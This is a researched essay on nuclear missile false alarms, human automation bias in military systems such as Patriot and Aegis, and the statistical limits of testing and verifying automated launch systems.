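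Time helped in every case, because people can tell an alarm is false when no missiles arrive. A system that waited for explosions, such as Perimeter, would not have retaliated in any of the four false alarms. Odom drew a similar conclusion in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* in June 1980. He wanted a command system that could survive a large attack and let the president respond later, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

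The American procedures also required stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if the warning was false. In *False Missile Alerts*, a later memo to Carter, Brown (1980) explained that the United States no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air all the time. Crews on the ground therefore had to prepare for take-off after any missile warning, however doubtful. Crews could easily shut the engines off again, so acting on a poor warning made sense. Launching a missile required much more evidence and the president's order.

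### Was low political tension the safeguard?

Low tension cannot explain all four outcomes, though it probably helped in 1995. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that it made officers sceptical of the 1979 warning from the beginning, but the National Security Archive notes that US-Soviet relations had worsened over the previous year. Brezhnev soon sent Carter a secret message calling the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". By June 1980, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and officers still rejected that month's false warnings within minutes. Petrov doubted his computer during one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

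However, none of the four alarms came when the two sides were close to fighting. An earlier one came on 28 October 1962, the last day of the main phase of the Cuban missile crisis, when a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators were running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred near Tampa at the predicted time. It had only a few minutes' warning, too little for much of a response, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would handle a longer alarm in a crisis.

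The political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented this and other Cold War accidents, thinks officials were too reassured by such outcomes. He believes they might have launched bombers or done something worse if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

### Alarms that people caused

People caused some of the dangers that others then had to stop. A person may have caused the November 1979 alarm, and a human mistake let through the test data from Australia. In 1995, Russian officials failed to pass on a warning that Norwegian officials had sent.

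The clearest example comes from Hawaii, where the sensors worked throughout. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across the state displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, telling people to seek shelter and that this was not a drill. In fact, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had begun an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recording he played included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". Although his colleagues understood that it was a drill, one officer believed the attack was real, chose the live alert on his computer and clicked to confirm it.

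The software did not require a second person to approve the alert. The military confirmed within about three minutes that no missile was coming, but the agency had not prepared a correction, and people waited 38 minutes for one on their phones. Some parents put their children into storm drains. A siren connected only to the military's sensors would not have sounded.

The officer in Hawaii was a human in the loop, and he judged wrongly. But he could only frighten people, and no American commander had to decide on a response based on his alert, because the military had its own data. The case is good evidence for requiring two people and a quick way to correct mistakes. It doesn't show that an automatic system would make fewer mistakes overall, since an automatic siren would also have raised a false alarm if it had received the false data of November 1979.

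### What near misses can prove

If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Survivors would therefore find only successes in the historical record, even if people were poor at catching false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors can treat their survival as evidence that the safeguards were good.

However, records would have survived a smaller failure, such as officers sending bombers towards the Soviet Union or one crew firing a missile after a mistaken warning. No known record describes a false missile warning that led to either. The senators' counts also cover thousands of conferences, only four of which reached the middle level. This suggests that American safeguards, and not just luck, kept false warnings from leading to an attack. The evidence about Soviet safeguards is weaker because no similar counts are public.

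Four successes cannot show how often people would catch a dangerous false alarm. A safeguard that caught only half of them would have a one in 16 chance of catching four in a row. One that caught 80 per cent would do so about 41 per cent of the time, yet it would miss one dangerous alarm in five. These calculations also assume that the four cases were independent and randomly chosen, but writers picked them because they were dramatic, and NORAD changed its procedures after each American alarm.

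The 147 possible threats are a larger sample than the four famous cases, but a less relevant one. Most of the 147 ended quickly and may have been easy to dismiss. A simple program might have rejected them too, so a long record of people correctly rejecting false alarms would not show that people were necessary.

All the alarms in this section were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the data would have been right each time. The cases show that people can reject false alarms, but not that they would recognise a real attack. This is why Hart and Goldwater's unanswered question matters. To judge officers fairly, researchers would also need to know how often officers miss realistic simulated attacks in exercises.

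Better machines might also have prevented the false alarms. After June 1980, NORAD added error-checking codes to its messages so that a computer could detect a changed digit. It also added alarms that sounded whenever an active missile warning went out. In 1983, more satellites viewing from different angles would have made a reflection less likely to register as a launch. The AI checks for broken sensors that Agahi proposes would not have caught the American faults by themselves, because the sensors were working and the errors arose in the computers and communications that handled the warnings.

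Better machines also fail in new ways. NORAD had just dealt with the problem of test data when a chip failed. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had still not stopped by 1985, and Bruce Blair wrote that failures had continued without triggering alerts. Engineers had made the system safer, because the later failures did less harm, but they still couldn't safely connect its output to a weapon.

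Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that careful people and sound procedures explain the absence of accidental nuclear war better than luck does. Sagan sees the same history as evidence that complex organisations cannot prevent every accident and are slow to learn from them. Both could accept that it would have been reckless to let the main computer launch missiles by itself, because warning computers have reported attacks for reasons their designers did not foresee. Some safeguard had to keep a false warning from triggering a launch. In the American cases, that safeguard was mostly an independent sensor and time to wait, and people used both. The record does not establish that only a person could have prevented a launch.

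### Records that could settle more

One of the most useful documents is the full report Hartinger sent the Air Force on the alarm of November 1979, with four months of test results. It might narrow down the cause and show exactly which forces reacted. By 2012, the National Security Archive had asked the government to declassify it. Another useful document is the classified version of the Senate inquiry.

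Even recently declassified records leave out important details. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo dated 14 June and declassified in January 2025, describes a conference call held to make sure every command understood the new rules for responding to a warning. The rules themselves are still blacked out. They would show how much freedom the officers had, and so whether judgement or procedure deserves more of the credit for stopping the false alarms.

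Russian records could do more to change the assessment. The log from Petrov's command centre would show when he called his superiors and whether the computer had already alerted the General Staff. The General Staff's own log would show whether anyone began preparing to launch. For 1995, the communications record from Yeltsin's briefcase would show how long the briefcase was active and whether his officers offered him a choice of strikes. A recorded order to prepare missiles in either case would make the claim of danger much more convincing. Logs showing that officers were only waiting for radar data would support the sceptics.

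Newer numbers would also help, since the published American counts of conferences end in the mid-1980s. The United States could release yearly totals for later decades without describing any sensor, and could add how often software or an officer identified the error first. The historical argument for relying on people would be much weaker if software now finds nearly all the errors first, and stronger if officers still catch errors that the software has passed.

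## Do people still judge for themselves when a machine advises them?

The officers who rejected the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare the warning computer's output with data straight from the sensors. Newer decision-support software combines the data itself and gives the officer a conclusion, so the officer has to decide whether to believe the machine instead of reading the evidence. People may accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion.

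In missile warning, automation bias could lead an officer to accept a false alarm, or to miss a real attack because the machine has not reported it. Algorithm aversion could lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning, or to believe in an attack that the machine has correctly ruled out.

Meehl's research suggests that people who override a good formula usually lose accuracy, so an officer who defers to a system with a better record may be making the best available choice. Deference alone therefore does not establish automation bias. An investigator also has to show that the person could have detected the machine's mistake. By that standard, two military accidents that researchers often cite are less clear examples of it than they first appear.

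### A friendly plane with a missile's symbol

Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

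The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. The Patriot's software defined anti-radiation missiles using models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the definition was so broad that a plane descending to land fitted it.

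The crew did make one check, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification. They could also have waited, and British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed the existing procedures. The misplaced trust was therefore mostly in the procedures, which the crew had not written.

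Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at during the invasion were friendly aircraft. A general responsible for air defence was worried by what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how it had arisen.

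*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training didn't cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made its users more confident. Crews rehearsed routines and had little practice in judging unclear cases, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

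The display may have made matters worse. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screens showed the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for a missile looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control. This is good evidence that people and software can fail together even with a human in the loop, but weaker evidence about individual psychology, because these crews did roughly what the Army had taught them.

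### An airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the plane accurately. The recordings in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a civilian identification code. In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking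 at his own console, and later explained that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

The belief that the plane was a fighter came from an earlier mistake. An operator had left his equipment trained on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and it picked up a brief military signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The crew also looked for the plane in the airline schedule. They missed it partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and the two airports were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

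Navy medical experts suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Several crew members added to the confusion by recalling an altitude of around 7,800 feet at about the time of firing. In one case, investigators worked out that the falling plane had been at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

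Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry contradicts them. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The crew overlooked correct data but did not overrule a correct recommendation, so this is algorithm aversion only in a loose sense.

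Senior officers disagreed about whether the airliner would have been saved if the captain had been told its correct altitude. The admiral who led the inquiry thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The general in charge of American forces in the region thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since the plane was flying towards the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, but it was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

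### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Accidents show that these errors happen, but not how often. To measure their frequency, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) gave a simplified version of the Patriot crew's task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Horowitz also worked on the experiments with automated nuclear threats, and Lauren Kahn studies military uses of AI.

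Participants learned to tell their own country's planes from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they tried to identify ten more planes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds, they then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the advice was right.

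People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as well tested had a small effect, raising the rate by slightly less than two percentage points when the adviser was an AI. People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. Those with a perfect practice score did so after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

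Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. They estimated that people with the lowest score would change their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling score and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They infer that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more understand its limits.

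However, changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice planes right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to listen to a supposedly well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows advice than of who follows it when they shouldn't.

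### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice.

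| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "well tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

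The paper is inconsistent about how often people changed their answers. The table uses the rates from the paper's main discussion, but the paper's summary statistics give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians.

The rates for following wrong advice look low partly because they include the rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice, they estimated a rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, so the cadets were still clearly less prone to automation bias. Their statistical model accounted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, and none of these explained the gap.

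The civilians took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because the task requires no knowledge of technology. But by 2025 many cadets had probably seen chatbots make confident mistakes, which could make anyone more careful. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI was on balance more accurate than people, while considerably more civilians agreed than disagreed. The civilians also came from nine countries. Military training may have helped the cadets, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of these other differences.

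The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. But their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it, close to the 516 that the analysis covers. The advice would have been right in about 258 of these, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten. That count probably includes many cadets who had already identified the plane correctly and kept their answer. If so, the experiment does not establish how common algorithm aversion was in either group.

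### A simulated nuclear warning

An undergraduate thesis studied a problem closer to the one Stanislav Petrov faced. The student asked 113 people to imagine five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each one, participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

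One group saw only the indicators. A second also saw a risk assessment, supposedly by an AI trained on military data, that proved reliable in the first four crises. A third group's AI made one glaring mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI in both AI groups put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike.

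In that last crisis, 31.4 per cent of the people with the reliable AI launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so the large difference depends on a few people's decisions.

The AI supposedly had only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so they could have noticed that its assessment didn't fit the evidence. That makes this a better test of automation bias than the Patriot accident. But the AI had just been right four times in a row, and participants might reasonably have thought it was better than they were at combining indicators. The thesis also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident analyst. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant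 expertise.

### When a better machine means a weaker check

In the thesis, the AI's good record made people more willing to follow its advice when that advice was disastrously wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

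One likely reason is that people rarely see the errors they are supposed to catch. Suppose an operator handles 20 reports a day. If the machine gets one report in ten wrong, the operator sees about two errors a day and learns to look for them. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the operator sees an error about once every 50 days. Checking then takes effort and almost always confirms that the machine was right, so the operator gradually stops checking carefully.

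| Per 10,000 reports | Poor machine | Good machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share the operator catches | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong reports caught | 900 | 2 |
| Wrong reports that get through | 100 | 8 |

The good machine is still much safer overall than a poor one, but its designers may count on a human check that has largely disappeared. If they assumed that the operator would still catch 90 per cent of errors, they would expect one wrong report to get through, when in fact eight would. That difference might be tolerable in an office, but not where one wrong report could start a nuclear war.

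Skills can decline too, as the Army acknowledged in its briefing on Patriot officers. Petrov was using a new system, and an officer who had relied on it for ten years without a false alarm might have found it harder to doubt.

### What might help

One remedy is to have people judge the evidence before they see the machine's advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results cannot show how much it helped. Even so, civilians followed wrong advice nearly a fifth of the time. Judging first also takes time, and warning teams have very little.

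Showing people the raw data worked well as a safeguard in the American false alarms, but it works less well if the data are harder to read or in the wrong place. Participants in the thesis experiment had all 25 indicators, yet nearly a third of those with the reliable AI launched. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on large screens that could not display altitude, which appeared only on smaller console readouts. Crowe recommended looking for a way to show on the large screens whether a plane was climbing or descending.

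Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that having the machine explain its conclusion can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or takes too much effort to follow. Prompting users to verify the output themselves appears to work better.

Another possibility is to tell people how thoroughly engineers have tested the machine. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater trust in a "well tested" adviser as a sign of good judgement. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying on such labels is sensible if they are honest, but an exaggerated claim about testing might mislead cadets more than civilians, who mostly ignored the label.

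Training people on the machine's failures has the most encouraging result. In the thesis, seeing a single failure brought the launch rate down to about the level of people without AI. But participants saw that failure only minutes before the final crisis, so nobody knows whether the effect would last for months. They also never faced a crisis in which the AI was right about an attack that the indicators did not make obvious. Seeing the failure may have made them better at spotting errors, or it may just have made them ignore the AI, replacing automation bias with algorithm aversion.

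General courses on AI could backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people who know a little about AI trust it most. Hawley quotes a more specific recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises". Such exercises would directly address the weakness in Patriot training, though Hawley's evidence comes from studying accidents, not from comparing crews with different training.

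Adding more people helps only if they judge separately. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the false report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had judged independently.

### From cadets to presidents

None of these experiments closely resembles the situation of a leader facing a reported attack. The cadets spent seconds on each plane and earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. A president would have minutes and advisers, and millions of lives would be at stake. That might make a president more careful, and horror at the consequences might lead them to reject any machine's recommendation. But stress, lack of time and years of good experience with the system could make them more likely to accept it. A president also couldn't check most of the evidence personally. The results are more relevant to the officers who assess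 a warning and report their confidence in it, since they have data to compare.

The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice. They did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how an officer might overlook a real attack. And because the advice was right only about half the time, participants could not develop the trust that comes from using an accurate machine.

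A better experiment would put serving warning officers in teams that report to former senior officials playing the leaders. The teams would use a highly accurate system for several weeks of routine exercises. Researchers would then introduce a few errors without notice, including both false alarms and missed attacks, along with some attacks that the system reported correctly. Some teams would see the AI's assessment first, some would record their own judgement first, and others would get the same assessment from a human analyst or no assessment at all. Researchers would measure how often each group made each kind of error and how much confidence it reported to the leaders. They would repeat the test months later to find out whether the effects of any training had lasted.

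The experiment would need more warning crews than most countries could spare. If 30 per cent of teams in one group endorsed a false alarm and 10 per cent in another did, researchers would need about 60 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each team would therefore probably have to face several errors, and would become more suspicious after the first one it noticed. The researchers would also have to keep the exercise completely separate from the live warning network to avoid a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979, and the officers would still know that no missiles were coming.

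## Can a launch system be tested for an attack that has never happened?

Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers have no real example to test a launch system on. They can run the software through thousands of practice attacks overnight, far more than researchers could give a warning crew. If the system passed enough of these tests, its supporters could argue that it deserved as much trust as the equipment that shuts down a reactor. But because attacks are so rare, most alarms will be false even if the sensor is very accurate.

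### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

chance that an alarm is real = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, the sensor would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

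This imaginary sensor gives one false alarm every 27 years, but the real American warning system did worse. The counts used in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) imply six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, or one every 14 months.

An alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real is still useful, because it means an attack is about 10,000 times more likely than it seemed before. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies Bayesian reasoning to the attack on Pearl Harbor, argues that even unlikely attacks can deserve a warning because their consequences are so severe. A 1 per cent chance could justify waking officials or starting aircraft engines, but it is far too low to justify launching missiles.

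A machine's confidence rating may not take the rarity of attacks into account. If the rating measures only how closely a signal resembles a launch, it can be high even when an attack is very unlikely. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Petrov said the Soviet system reported its false alarm of 1983 with the "highest" confidence.

The result depends heavily on the daily chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. If officials believed that a crisis had raised it to one in a thousand, the same sensor's alarm would be 91 per cent likely to be real under the formula. Bruce Blair, quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett's paper, described a similar effect at NORAD. The command in effect gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions the same weight as satellites or radar, and any two of the three could justify high confidence. In a crisis, therefore, one false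 alarm might have been enough to justify it. Officers could even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

### When two sensors fail together

An alarm is much more reliable when a second, fully independent sensor of the same quality confirms it. Over the same 100 million days, the two sensors would both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and they would give a false alarm on the same day only once. An alarm from both would be about 99 per cent likely to be real.

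This improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. The table shows what happens if some false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms in 100 million days | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 49% |
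| 1 in 10 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

If just one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, a joint alarm is about as likely to be false as real.

Combining satellites with radar reduces this risk, but data from both may pass through the same computers, where the American faults of 1979 and 1980 arose. Mishra and Reiner describe newer NORAD software, called Pathfinder, that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. This helps officers assess threats faster, but if they saw only the combined picture, a software error could look like agreement among the sensors. A research rocket like the one Norway launched in 1995 could also cause a false alarm in both systems, because satellites and radar would both correctly detect it.

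Using several different programs provides less protection than one might expect. Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to agree before their automatic system responds. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written at two universities from the same specification. Each program was extremely reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed together substantially more often than they would have if they failed independently.

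One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs would fail together once in a million inputs if their failures were independent, but here they fail together once in 10,000.

Even so, requiring two kinds of sensor is much safer than relying on one. Barrett and colleagues use "launch under attack" for a policy that requires both satellite and radar reports, and "launch on warning" for one that accepts either. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, an earlier thesis by a navy lieutenant named Marsh, found accidental war significantly more likely with launch on warning.

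### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

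To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial a day, this would take 82 years. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

Even this would be too weak for a launch system, because one false launch order in 10,000 days is one every 27 years. In the earlier invented example of automatic retaliation, one additional accidental launch per thousand years cancelled out the benefit. Showing a lower rate than that would take 3,000 years of operation without a false order. Running a hundred copies for 30 years would not be a substitute, because copies of the same program receiving the same sensor data would make the same mistakes.

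Engineers can fix the faults they find, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from tests of a command and control system. By the 130th failure, engineers had spent nearly 12 times as long on testing as they had by the 40th, but the expected time until the next failure had risen less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to be confident in the repaired system.

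### Can simulated attacks count?

The 30,000 trials must be independent and must resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Computers can easily simulate that many attacks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that faster and cheaper machines have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But confidence in the results then depends on the software that generates the test data and on the method for deciding whether each response was right.

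Suppose the designers of a set of simulations expect a real attack to begin with many missiles, so they make every simulated attack begin that way. Running 30,000 of these simulations tests the system's response to large attacks very well, but it can't show whether the designers' expectation is correct. If a real attack began with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders, all the test results might be irrelevant.

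Simulated attacks can therefore test whether the system responds correctly to the kinds of attack its designers imagined. They are also useful for rejecting bad systems, since a system that fails a realistic simulation isn't ready to control missiles. But passing simulations does not establish how often the system would fail in a real attack.

Machine learning adds a difficulty, because the software needs examples to learn from as well as to be tested on. It can learn what a missile launch looks like from the many launches that satellites have recorded. But none of those launches began a nuclear attack, so a program trained only on real events could get a perfect score by never reporting an attack. Designers would have to add simulated attacks, and the software might learn the simulator's quirks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control,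 and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a 2025 workshop thought AI was riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult.

A war would also change the conditions the software was built for. Some satellites and radars might be out of action, nuclear explosions might disturb the remaining radars, and hundreds of missiles might appear at once. AI systems often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. A system that had been accurate through decades of peace could therefore become unreliable in the first minutes of a war.

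Finally, an enemy might feed the system false signals, as O'Brien warned. The rule of three would then be unreliable, because it assumes that difficult cases are as rare in use as in testing. An enemy who found a fault that appeared once in a million random tests could try to trigger it every time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends mock attacks on both the software and its operators, including when the operators are tired or distracted. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses but can't show that none remain.

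### What a mathematical proof can show

Engineers can sometimes avoid thousands of tests through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. For example, they might prove that a launch program never issues an order unless both the satellite and the radar channels report an attack. The proof would establish this more firmly than any number of tests could, but it would not show that the reports were true.

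The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith explained this limit in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a meeting of physicians opposed to nuclear war. He distinguished between a program, the model of the world on which its designers based it, and the world itself. A proof can show that the program meets a specification written in terms of the model, but not that the model fits the world. Smith thought there was no theory that could establish that fit.

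His simplest example is a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification requires two numbers that multiply to give the original. The programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. This meets the specification, so the programmer changes it to rule out 1. The program could then return −1 and −14.

A launch system might be intended to fire only if an attack is real. But its program receives electrical signals, so engineers have to translate "real attack" into patterns in those signals. In 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook the moon for missiles. Its designers had left the moon out of their model, and Smith argued that a proof of the program's correctness would probably not have exposed the omission. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, a fact outside the radar's model.

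Smith also pointed out that engineers at the time could verify programs of only a few hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence system needed at least ten million. That objection has weakened because verification tools have improved greatly. His main argument still holds, because even a perfect tool needs someone to specify what the program should do.

A system can fail even when each part meets its own specification. Nancy Leveson, who wrote the Nautilus Institute paper that opposes AI in nuclear command, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

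### People are untested too

Supporters of automation can reply that no president or warning officer has faced a large nuclear attack either. Smith largely accepted this point. He thought a decision to destroy Europe within seconds should make us uneasy whether a machine or a person made it, because either would rely on an incomplete model of the situation. He suggested looking for ways to slow the weapons down through treaties.

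The statistical evidence for human reliability is indeed weak. A short run of successes, such as the four famous false alarms, cannot rule out a high failure rate, and there is even less evidence about leaders. To estimate how likely a leader is to launch after a serious false alarm in quiet times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, Boris Yeltsin's response to the Norwegian rocket. They began by treating every probability as equally likely, and after one case without a launch, the average estimate was still one in three. They had no case from a crisis, so they kept their starting assumption for crises. These figures reflect the lack of data more than how leaders behave. Their 90 per cent range for the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

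The reply therefore refutes any claim that people have proved reliable in a nuclear attack. There is also no record to show whether people or machines are more likely to miss a real one. But people do have a record of handling false alarms in the live system, which a new machine could begin to build in the trial run without weapons proposed earlier.

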